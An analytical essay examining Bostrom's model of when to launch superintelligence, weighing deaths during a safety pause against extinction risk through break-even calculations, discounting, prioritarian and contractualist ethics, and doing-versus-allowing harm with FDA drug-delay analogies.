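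For the person with 40 years left and a 1,400-year reward, missing the best moment makes very little difference. Launching immediately gives 1,120 years on average, waiting eight months gives 1,121, and waiting five years gives about 1,094, a loss of 2%. So even on these assumptions, a pause of several years would be a small mistake, provided the risk fell by a tenth each year.

The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, it is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast progress removes most of it within a short wait.

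In this model, a year of successful safety work also shortens the remaining wait by exactly a year, so the end date stays the same. But if the work stalled with the risk still at 20%, the best wait would drop to zero, because further delay would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk. Many people would instead see a stalled safety programme as a reason to keep waiting.

### What one year has to buy

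The break-even reduction follows from the same quantities. Someone who launches now has a 1 − p0 chance of getting the long life. If she waits a year, she has an m0 chance of dying first, so waiting costs her m0 × (1 − p0) of that chance. In return she gets a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or m1. For the first year of delay to pay, the launch risk must therefore fall by at least

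m0(1 − p0) − m1.

For someone with 40 years left, the risk must fall by 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points, to justify a year of delay. In the example above, safety work cuts the risk by 2 points in the first year, which is just enough, and by 1.8 points in the second, which is too little, so the best wait is less than a year. Someone with 60 years left needs a fall of 1.3 points, and someone with ten years left needs about 8.

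For some patients, no reduction would be enough. If a woman has more than a 20% chance of dying this year, even a year's delay that removed all the danger would lower her chance of reaching the long life. This assumes a successful launch would save her almost at once. If she would die while the treatments were still in trials, any delay would be better for her.

### A death rate three times too high

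The model's 2.5% annual hazard of death is more than three times the world's current death rate. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.76%. Bostrom's paper does not make this comparison.

A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it spreads their deaths evenly over those years. Most deaths actually come in old age, so a person with 40 years left is very unlikely to die in the next one. The simplification matters little over a century, but it greatly exaggerates the number of deaths over a delay of a few years, which is what most people are arguing about.

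With the actual death rate, the break-even reduction is 0.0076 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.5 percentage points. The next table shows how much it varies with age, again assuming a starting risk of 20% and 1,400 years after success.

| Person or group | Chance of dying this year | Fall in risk that repays a year's delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An American in their thirties | 0.25% | 0.13 points |
| World average | 0.76% | 0.5 points |
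| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 1.9 points |
| An American aged 80 | About 5% | About 4 points |

Correcting the death rate changes the best wait even more. With that rate fixed at 0.76%, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is a little too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. If their death rate rose to 0.9% over ten years, the best wait would be nine or ten years.

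The correction doesn't always favour waiting. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay cuts it by 0.5 percentage points. Repaying that delay would take a cut of about 0.65 points, so it is still best not to wait.

### Impatience, caution and a better life

Bostrom also adjusts the model for how people value their years. With a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it. This reduces the value of the 1,400 years far more than that of the present 40, which favours waiting. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, discounting favours launching sooner, because people want the better life to start soon.

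He then accounts for people's caution. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, which suggests that the thousandth extra year matters less to them than the tenth. The table shows how long it is best to wait when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the person cares about | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
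| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of years only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Distant years count for less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting also changes the now-or-never answer. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the present 40 are worth about 18, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. People who cite the 97% should add that it assumes someone cares as much about a year in the thirtieth century as about next year.

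Bostrom's allowance for caution looks small. He takes it from research in health economics, but it implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling the value of her remaining life, which many people would surely refuse. Evidence about ordinary lifespans may not apply to a gamble on centuries of life. A larger allowance for caution would lengthen the waits.

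### A short pause at the end

In his fuller models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes faster at some stages than at others. If developers need five years to build superintelligence, and safety work cuts an initial risk of 20% by a tenth each year, the risk is about 12% when the system is built. Researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that from this point the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the following year, 10% a year for five more, and 2% a year after that.

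The best pause in this case lasts three and a half months, the same length as the fastest stage, and lowers the risk to about 8%. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. His approach is to develop AI quickly, then slow down when it is close to deployment.

If people could shorten the five years of development as well as delay the launch, the best launch date with a 20% initial risk would be 3.7 years earlier than planned. They would build the system as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. On these numbers, slowing research today would be a mistake, and any pause should come after the system is built.

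But Bostrom chose the rates for each stage to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models as from the finished system, there is less reason to hurry towards it. Competition also limits how long a late pause can last. The American lead over China that Amodei describes might be long enough for a pause of three and a half months, but not for one of 1.3 years.

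A fixed pause is crude because nobody will know the true risk when the system is ready. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests in five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. In the five-year example, with the initial risk unknown, launching only when the results are good enough doubles the average wait, from 1.5 to 3 years, and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another case, good results shorten the average wait by two years. All this assumes that the people in charge would act on the results.

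Better medicine before launch would also reduce deaths during a delay, which would justify a longer one. For an existing system with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years at the model's present death rate, but 6.3 years if that rate had already fallen to the 0.07% that superintelligence is supposed to deliver. Some readers complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is, although it could change the answer more than most of what he does model.

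### Other estimates of the break-even point

Matthew Barnett reached a similar trade-off with simpler arithmetic. In a forum debate, he supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of the world's population. Halving the risk would save an average of 1%, so the pause would lose more lives than it saved. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would do so, since about 1.7% of people would die in the meantime.

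By Barnett's figures, each year of delay must reduce risk by about 0.83 percentage points to break even. Another participant in the debate accepted a threshold of roughly one point for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to reduce risk by notably more than that.

Barnett's threshold depends on the weak assumption that faster AI would have saved all 680 million. If it would have saved only 1% to 45% of them, the range in the lung cancer cases, the threshold would fall to between 0.008 and 0.37 points.

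When a delay would postpone something less than the end of ageing, it is easier to count lives. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. A delay that caused 810,000 deaths, the high estimate for lung cancer, would break even if it cut the risk by one hundredth of a point. So the demanding thresholds apply only if AI would soon prevent deaths from nearly every cause. Someone who expects better cancer drugs but no cure for ageing should accept a delay for a much smaller gain in safety.

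In a later exchange with Barnett, a participant who gives weight to the long-term future said a year of delay would need to reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That estimate accounts for the chance that a war or another shock during the delay would leave the world less able to handle AI. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, the same person would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.002 percentage points.

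The participant also guessed that ordinary moral views would lead to a figure near 0.1, because people are more troubled by children losing their future than by deaths in old age. Barnett thought it would be closer to 1, since societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. A third participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and suggested 0.01. These figures are impressions of what people value, and they differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

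The two sides disagree just as much about what a pause would achieve. Barnett expects even a long, well-timed pause to lower the risk by only a tiny amount, while the participant who proposed 0.1 thinks a five-year pause could easily halve it. Halving a 20% risk over five years cuts it by an average of 2 points a year, enough to justify the delay for nearly everyone except the old and the very sick. Halving a 2% risk cuts it by only 0.2 points a year, which is enough for a healthy person in their thirties but below Barnett's threshold and the world average in the table.

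### Spending money instead of time

Spending money on safety is an alternative to delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much people should be willing to pay for safety if they care only about themselves. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output per person. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

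How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of output.

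Jones then varied these assumptions in ten million simulations. With no weight on future generations, the best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1%, or about $300 billion a year in the United States, in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. These percentages can't be used to set a budget, since nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars buys, but they show that people who care only about those now alive can have good reason to spend heavily on safety.

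Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead, so this isn't an argument for a pause. Valuing lives at $10 million wouldn't show whether delay is worthwhile either, since the lives of people who die waiting are worth the same amount. In earlier work, Jones found that people may reasonably accept fairly large risks to get AI if it lowers death rates, a conclusion similar to Bostrom's.

A delay is worth more when someone funds the research meant to happen during it. If extra spending made the launch risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait for the person with 40 years left in Bostrom's first timing model would rise from eight months to 2.6 years. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 3%.

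### What people value besides their own years

Häggström objects that the model leaves out much of what people care about. It counts only how long and how well they live, but a grandmother may also want her grandchildren to grow up, and many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. He guesses that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to a thousand. Although this guess isn't based on a survey, it is a fair challenge to a model that is supposed to describe people's interests.

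Bostrom does consider love for other people. A grandmother may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, but a young man may want to hurry for the sake of his parents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This argument covers affection between people now alive, but not the wish that there be people in the future at all.

That wish can greatly lower the break-even point. If a woman values humanity's survival as much as her own 1,400 years, a successful launch protects twice as much of what she cares about, so a year of delay needs to lower the risk by only half as much. If she values it four times as much as her own long life, the required reduction falls to a fifth. With the world's actual death rate, the required reduction drops from 0.5 points to about 0.1, the figure from the forum debate.

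An earlier paper, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), uses the same kind of calculation but counts only humanity's survival, not individual deaths. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this model, the danger of waiting to launch it is that something else might wipe out humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has dropped to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take nearly thirty years, compared with eight months for the person with 40 years left.

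Bostrom notes that because his model uses averages, the launch risk could also stand for the share of people who die. A 20% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. One reader argued that almost everybody would refuse to sacrifice a fifth of humanity to give the rest longer lives, and that a 20% chance of extinction is worse because it might leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people would object to the sacrifice because its result is unequal. Both points are reasonable explanations of why the sacrifice might be worse than the gamble, but they don't show that the gamble is acceptable.

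When a reader made much the same complaint as Häggström, Bostrom agreed that people have wishes the model ignores. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write. He says that counting only existing people's interests could be one voice in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision, but he doesn't claim it is the right view. Anyone who gives even a modest share of the votes to humanity's future should therefore want to wait longer than his tables suggest, if waiting makes the launch safer.

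## Whether the worse off should count for more

In the timing model's averages, a year of life has the same value whoever lives it. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the old, the sick and the poor want superintelligence sooner than other people do, giving their interests extra weight should bring the best launch date forward. Bostrom argues that it does, which makes the charge against safety advocates a moral argument for speed.

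Derek Parfit (1997) introduces the idea with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get treatment if the family moved to the city, but moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child more than the city would help the disabled one. Nagel thinks the disabled child's need is still more urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes utilitarianism as indifferent to how well off the people who gain or lose already are, so a utilitarian would choose the suburbs.

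Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake. Extinction would make everyone equal, which an egalitarian might have to count as a small point in its favour. According to *Prioritarianism* (2014), a prioritarian sees an improvement only where somebody's life gets better.

In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim transform each person's well-being before adding it up, using a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases. The square root is a simple example. Raising someone from 4 units of well-being to 5 adds 0.24 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds 0.05, so the same gain counts nearly five times as much for the person who has less.

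### One launch date for two people

Bostrom argues that the worse off should favour speed because they have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds.

Suppose a woman of 78 has ten years left to live and a man of 20 has sixty. A launch today would have a 50% chance of killing them both, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. If the launch succeeds, each can expect to live another 1,400 years. The timing formula gives a best wait of about four months for her and nearly thirteen years for him, but they have to share one launch date. The table shows the best date under different weights and each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch.

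| Whose years count for more | Best wait | Risk at launch | Her chance | His chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only hers count | 4 months | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| Hers count double | 2.4 years | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| Both count equally | 4.2 years | 32% | 45% | 63% |
| His count double | 6.8 years | 24% | 38% | 67% |
| Only his count | 12.7 years | 13% | 24% | 70% |

Giving her twice the weight brings the launch forward by almost two years. With realistic death rates, all the waits would be longer, but she would still want the earlier date.

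Bostrom mentions a small effect in the other direction. Old people mostly love people younger than themselves, so if an old person's wishes get extra weight, some of that weight goes to the interests of her grandchildren, who would rather wait.

All of this assumes that she is the worse off. If he is, giving priority to the worse off delays the launch by more than two and a half years.

### Four ways to compare lifespans

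The older person will die sooner but has already lived 58 years longer than the younger one. Bostrom considers four ways to decide which of them is worse off in lifespan.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years remaining | She is, with 10 against his 60 | Earlier |
| Years already had | He is, with 20 against her 78 | Later |
| Total years | He is at today's death rates, with 80 against her 88; she is if medical progress adds more than eight years to his life | Later, or earlier if progress is fast |
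| A "full cup" of about seventy years | He is, because he might die before seventy | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years people have already had. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let either live to fifty. It seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years so far. Most people would probably agree, but the two also have the same total lifespan, so the example equally supports counting total years.

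Measured by total years lived, Bostrom expects the old in rich countries to be worse off, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. People now aged about eighty would have the shortest lives. This depends on how fast medicine progresses. Life expectancy in the European Union rose by about eight months between 2014 and 2024, a decade that included the pandemic. At that pace, the man of 20 would gain roughly four years by the time he was old, and he would still have the shorter life. At two years a decade, a rate many rich countries reached in the twentieth century, he would gain twelve years.

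The result is clearer if a cure for ageing would arrive even without superintelligence. People who died just before it arrived would have far shorter lives than those who lived to see it, so giving priority to the worse off would favour speeding up AI.

The full cup view makes the biggest difference. It holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but that living far beyond seventy adds little. Suppose a 20-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching seventy without superintelligence and a 96.5% chance after a successful launch. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, a launch today improves her chance only if

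(1 − x) × 0.965 > 0.8,

which means a risk below 17%. If every year counted equally, as in the now-or-never calculation, she could accept a risk of up to 96%. In a country where only half of 20-year-olds reach seventy, the full cup limit would be 48%, provided the new medicine arrived there at once. So even this view lets young people in poor countries accept more risk than young people in rich ones.

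Bostrom thinks people find the full cup view attractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and failing health. If medicine restored an eighty-year-old woman to youthful health and her friends would live as long as she would, it is hard to see why her next decade would be worth less than anyone else's. This is persuasive about what the years are worth to her, but someone could accept that she would enjoy them and still think other people should get their first seventy years before she gets another seventy.

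### Fair innings

That thought is close to the *fair innings* view in health ethics, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the economist Alan Williams in 1997. An innings is a player's turn to bat in cricket. On this view, someone who dies well short of a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life, and so should have a stronger claim to scarce health care than someone who has already had that share. If people normally lived to 500, a full cup would still be seventy years, but a fair innings, as Bostrom points out, would be about 500.

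The fair innings argument distinguishes the old from the poor, while the charge against safety advocates groups them together. According to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, the average age at death in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023 was 38 for women and 36 for men. In high-income countries it was 81 for women and 75 for men. The African figures are low partly because the population is young, so more of the people at risk of dying are children. Still, hardly anyone who takes fair innings seriously would give an 85-year-old American priority over a mother dying at 35 in Niger.

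The view doesn't settle when to launch, though. The people who will miss a fair innings include 45-year-old cancer patients, who need a cure quickly, but a catastrophe would deprive every child in the world of a fair innings.

### Outcomes and prospects

Bostrom decides who deserves priority by looking at how people's lives would go without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how lives turn out, including if the launch goes wrong. In total years lived, a child who dies at five in a catastrophe is far worse off than a woman who dies of heart failure at 88.

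Suppose a prioritarian adds up the logarithms of people's total lifespans, so that an extra year counts ten times as much at five as at fifty. A five-year-old with 74 years left would then gain from a launch now, compared with no launch ever, only if

(1 − x) × ln(1,405) + x × ln(5) > ln(79).

The highest acceptable risk for her is 51%, down from 95% when all years count equally. For the woman of 78, it falls only from 99% to 96%. This way of giving priority makes a launch harder to justify, mostly because of the young. So prioritarianism by itself doesn't favour speed. The argument for speed works only if priority depends on people's prospects without AI and lifespan is measured in a way that makes the old worse off.

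### Are the poor in more of a hurry?

People in poor countries die younger, but a larger share of them are young. In 2017, 70.6% of people in low-income countries were under thirty, compared with 35.1% in high-income countries, according to *Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017*. Bostrom argues that the poor still have fewer years left on average, though their youth narrows the gap.

The figures suggest the opposite. Combining those age groups with recent life tables gives an average of roughly 47 remaining years in low-income countries and 42 in high-income ones. This estimate is rough but probably understates the difference, because life tables leave out future medical progress and young people have more of it ahead of them. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* makes the related point that young people in poorer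 countries can now expect to live long enough for the diseases of old age to matter to them. Bostrom's claim is better supported within a rich country, where poor people usually die earlier than rich people of the same age.

The case for hurrying on behalf of the global poor must therefore depend on how much better their lives would become. The next table compares a typical European, with about 40 years left to live, and a typical African, with about 50. The risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

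| Years left | Life after a successful launch | Best wait, all years equal | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 50 | Twice as good | 11.0 years | 7.7 years |
| 50 | Five times as good | 10.9 years | 5.4 years |

If all years count equally, the African should want to wait longer than the European, however good life becomes, because 1,400 extra years matter far more than anything before the launch. With a 3% discount rate and a fivefold improvement in quality of life, the African should want the launch about a year sooner than the European. Such an improvement is plausible for someone living on $3 a day, but only if the new wealth reaches them soon.

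The treatment might reach the worse off late, as new treatments usually have in poor countries. If the woman with ten years left lived somewhere that got the treatment ten years late, her chance of receiving it after a launch today would fall from 50% to 18%, and no launch date would give her much better odds. Faster distribution would help her far more than a faster launch. A prioritarian who wants to speed up AI for her sake should want to fund distribution first.

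### Having less to lose

The claim that badly off people have less to lose can lead to the claim that their lives are worth less. Anyone who gives a sick or poor person's life a low score for quality, which that person might not accept, will count the person's death as a small loss and find it easy to justify gambling with their life.

In 1998, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more than they would. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less. Bostrom cites these results against the full cup view. They count equally against his own claim that the sick and the old have less to lose, because these patients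 valued a year in poor health almost as highly as a year in good health.

The patients in the study did have fewer years left, so part of the claim still holds. But they were choosing whether to accept a sure loss of time in exchange for better health, not whether to gamble on centuries of youth. A patient who refuses to give up five weeks for better health might still accept a dangerous operation that could give her forty years.

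An advocate of speed could reply that people who turn down the gamble are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to a version that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. His objection is especially strong when the case for speed is supposed to put the worse off first, since it would be odd to give someone's interests extra weight and then ignore what she says they are.

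### Comparing complaints one at a time

Prioritarians still add people's gains and losses together, so enough small benefits can outweigh one person's death. *Contractualists* reject such sums and judge a policy by whether it can be justified to each person it affects, taken one at a time. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an action is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. To choose between two policies, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against each and pick the policy with the weaker one.

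Risk makes this difficult. A vaccine might protect a million children from a dangerous disease but kill one of them, with nobody able to tell in advance which. Every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, but the child who dies has as strong a complaint as anyone can have. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends judging complaints by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*), which would allow the vaccine. The alternative is to judge them by what actually happens to people (*ex post*).

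The next comparison is between a patient's complaint against delaying superintelligence by a year and a healthy five-year-old's complaint against launching it today. The launch risk is 20% today and will be 18% in a year.

| If the launch succeeds | The patient's complaint against delay | The child's complaint against launching now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cure for ageing arrives at once | With a 40% chance of dying this year, her chance of the long life falls by 31 points | Her chance of the long life is 2 points lower |
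| The cure arrives ten years later | With a 10% chance of dying each year, her chance falls by 2.2 points | 2 points lower |
| A treatment arrives ten years later and adds ten years of life | None; she gains slightly from the delay | An extra 2% chance of losing 74 years |

If the cure comes at once, the patient's complaint is about fifteen times as strong as the child's, so ex ante contractualism favours launching. The number of children makes no difference, because no child can complain of more than the two percentage points added to her own risk of death. Across about two billion children, that added risk means 40 million deaths on average. Many people will find this disregard for numbers harder to accept than anything in prioritarianism.

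If the cure takes ten years to arrive, people who are dying now would probably miss it anyway, so the strongest complaint comes from somebody whose yearly chance of dying is about 11%. That complaint is only 0.2 points stronger than the child's, and the uncertainty about the inputs is much larger than that, so the view gives no clear verdict. It does give a clear verdict in the last case, because waiting leaves nobody worse off.

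Ex ante judgments also depend on what is known about each person. Suppose two women have the same cancer, but only one has had a scan. The one with the diagnosis has terrible prospects and so a strong complaint against delay. The other looks healthy, so on the available evidence she has almost no complaint, although the delay will harm her just as much. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticizes such views for making information about personal identity morally significant. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, also finds the approach's implications too hard to accept and concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post.

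But judging by outcomes doesn't settle this case either. If the launch goes wrong, the child dies at five. If governments delay a launch that would have gone well, the patient dies of something an earlier launch would have cured. Both complaints are about as serious as possible. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong complaints, and a catastrophe would kill far more people. Yet if probability made no difference, the same reasoning would forbid a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk. James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the general problem that ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks most public policies create, while a fully ex ante test is hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

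A contractualist could instead discount each complaint by the chance that anyone at all will have it, which favours the patient. If the cure is real, someone who would have lived will almost certainly die because of a year's delay. A 20% extinction risk, by contrast, means a 20% chance that the launch kills everyone and an 80% chance that it kills no one.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. The child could then complain of having lived under the threat of extinction even if the launch went well. But the patient could also complain that a delay prolongs the time she lives under the threat of her disease. The compromise adds a complaint on each side, and it doesn't settle which burden is heavier without some way of comparing them.

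## Harm, withheld benefit and consent

A patient who dies of a disease while waiting for a cure may lose as much as a child killed in a catastrophe by something people built. Many supporters of a slowdown think the difference in cause matters, because slower AI would at worst fail to save people, while faster AI could kill them. Matthew Barnett argues for speed in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) because of what AI could do for billions of people alive today, and he thinks that stopping a cure harms the patients who needed it.

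If faster AI endangers people, it also matters whether they agreed to the risk. The same question applies to people who would have to wait longer for AI's benefits under a slowdown.

### The surgeon, the scientist and the factory

Barnett argued in the comments under Bostrom's timing paper that if he got cancer and someone prevented a cure from being developed until it was too late, that person would have harmed him, even if they called it a "foregone benefit".

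A critic replied by comparing a scientist who retires a year before he would have discovered a cure with a factory that emits a carcinogen and gives somebody cancer. A patient can sue the factory but not the scientist, and the critic took this as a sign that only the factory did harm. Barnett answered that someone who stops a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient. Barnett thinks a government that forces AI companies to stop speeding up medicine does the same, whereas the retiring scientist merely stops helping.

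The critic agreed about the surgeon but denied that force was the reason. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, even though nobody has used force. The critic thought that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people whom the scientist's later discoveries might have saved.

When someone blocks help, how close the help was seems to matter more than whether they used force. If the scientist has already made the cure and a hospital is waiting for it, a gunman who locks the laboratory does something about as bad as stopping the surgeon. If he instead ends the career of a first-year medical student who would have become a surgeon, he wrongs her, but few people would say he killed the patients she would have treated fifteen years later. A law that switched off a model already in use at a clinic would resemble stopping the surgeon, while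 one that postponed a training run would be more like stopping the student, since the run might or might not help someone find a drug that reached patients in the late 2030s.

But distance doesn't make the deaths unimportant. Poisoning a factory's neighbours is a harm even though nobody can tell which of them will get cancer in twenty years. If a year's delay to AI led to 18,000 more deaths from lung cancer, the low estimate in the earlier calculation, those who died would be real people, even if nobody could ever identify them.

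Barnett asked why it should matter whether anyone could sue, since the patients would be dead either way. Lawsuits are a poor test of morality, and the law doesn't clearly favour the critic, because American courts can hold a person liable for intentionally stopping someone else from giving aid that would have prevented an injury. The critic also pointed out that most people would blame the disease, and that patients have no right to a scientist's work unless public money has already paid for it.

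By the end, the two were closer than they had seemed. The critic accepted that anyone who dies is harmed, and objected only to holding regulators responsible, because people demand a stronger justification for a policy that does harm than for one that fails to help. Barnett admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

### Blocking someone else's rescue

Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Pushing a boulder onto a hiker is doing harm, while letting a falling boulder hit a hiker that one could have saved is allowing it. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that people's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their right to be helped, so doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it.

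A compulsory slowdown fits neither description neatly, because the government acts but the disease causes the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses similar "safety net" cases. In one, from Jeff McMahan, a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away, which seems to count as killing him. In another, a woman learns that her accountant is about to give a tenth of her income to save people in a poor village, and she phones to stop him. She seems only to let the villagers die.

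McMahan thinks that someone who removes protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either isn't working yet or needs further effort to keep working. A company that delays its own model is like the woman who stops her own donation. A government that stops a company blocks help that someone else would have given, so on this test it does harm. This assumes that an undiscovered cure can count as protection, which is far from obvious.

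Other philosophers treat these cases as a separate category. Matthew Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is usually no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the means of rescue don't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people should make a greater sacrifice to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid merely allowing harm, but a smaller one than to avoid doing harm. On both views, a government needs a better reason for a compulsory slowdown than a company needs for a voluntary one.

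These cases leave out the danger that the rescuer creates for others. Frances Kamm imagines driving five people to hospital for life-saving treatment when the only way to arrive in time is to run over someone blocking the road. Kamm thinks the driver must not do it. If she is right, a police officer who stops the car doesn't wrong the five passengers, although they will die. Even if they had a claim to a lift, it didn't extend to one that kills somebody else.

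The argument weakens as the danger shrinks. No sensible police officer would stop an ambulance because it had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian. So whether a slowdown wrongs the sick depends heavily on how dangerous the AI is to everyone else.

| What happens | Closest case | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company delays its own model | The woman stops her own donation | It allows harm |
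| A government stops a model that endangers nobody | The enemy pulls away the net, though without the malice | It does harm, or something worse than allowing it |
| A government stops a model that seriously endangers others | The officer stops the car | It probably wrongs nobody |
| A company releases a model that kills people | The factory emits a carcinogen | It does harm |

Each side can describe the other as interfering, because they start from different baselines. A slowdown takes something from patients compared with a world in which AI companies carry on as they are, but the companies expose everyone to a new danger compared with one in which nobody builds superintelligence.

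The choice of baseline can change people's judgement even when the outcomes are identical. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one plan would save 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it. Someone who hears that a pause would "kill" patients may likewise disagree with someone who hears that it would "postpone a benefit", even if they accept the same facts.

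Kamm thinks the right baseline is what would happen if the person in question did nothing. That means continued development for a government considering a slowdown, and no launch for a company considering one. But the government is responding to the company's action, which gives the government some of the police officer's justification if the danger is serious.

### The invisible graveyard

Governments already make sick people wait for treatments to protect others. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

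Critics who think the FDA approves drugs too slowly call the people who die waiting for good ones its "invisible graveyard". If a regulator approves a bad drug, the victims appear on the news, but if she delays a good one, nobody knows which patients it would have saved. She therefore has a reason to be too cautious, even if she cares equally about both groups of patients.

Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, are the usual example. European patients got several of them years before Americans did. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But after several years of prescribing it, British doctors found that practolol seriously damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American caution protected people from practolol but also delayed their access to safer beta-blockers, which the FDA did not approve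 for heart attack survivors until 1981.

Delaying a good drug can do more harm than approving a bad one, or less, depending partly on how common bad drugs are. Suppose a promising new drug usually saves 10,000 people a year, but one such drug in ten instead kills 100,000 people before doctors notice. A year of trials that catches every bad drug then leads to 9,000 deaths on average by delaying good drugs but prevents 10,000, so the trials are worth running. If only one drug in twenty is bad, the same trials lead to 9,500 deaths and prevent 5,000, so the deaths from delay are a good reason to skip them.

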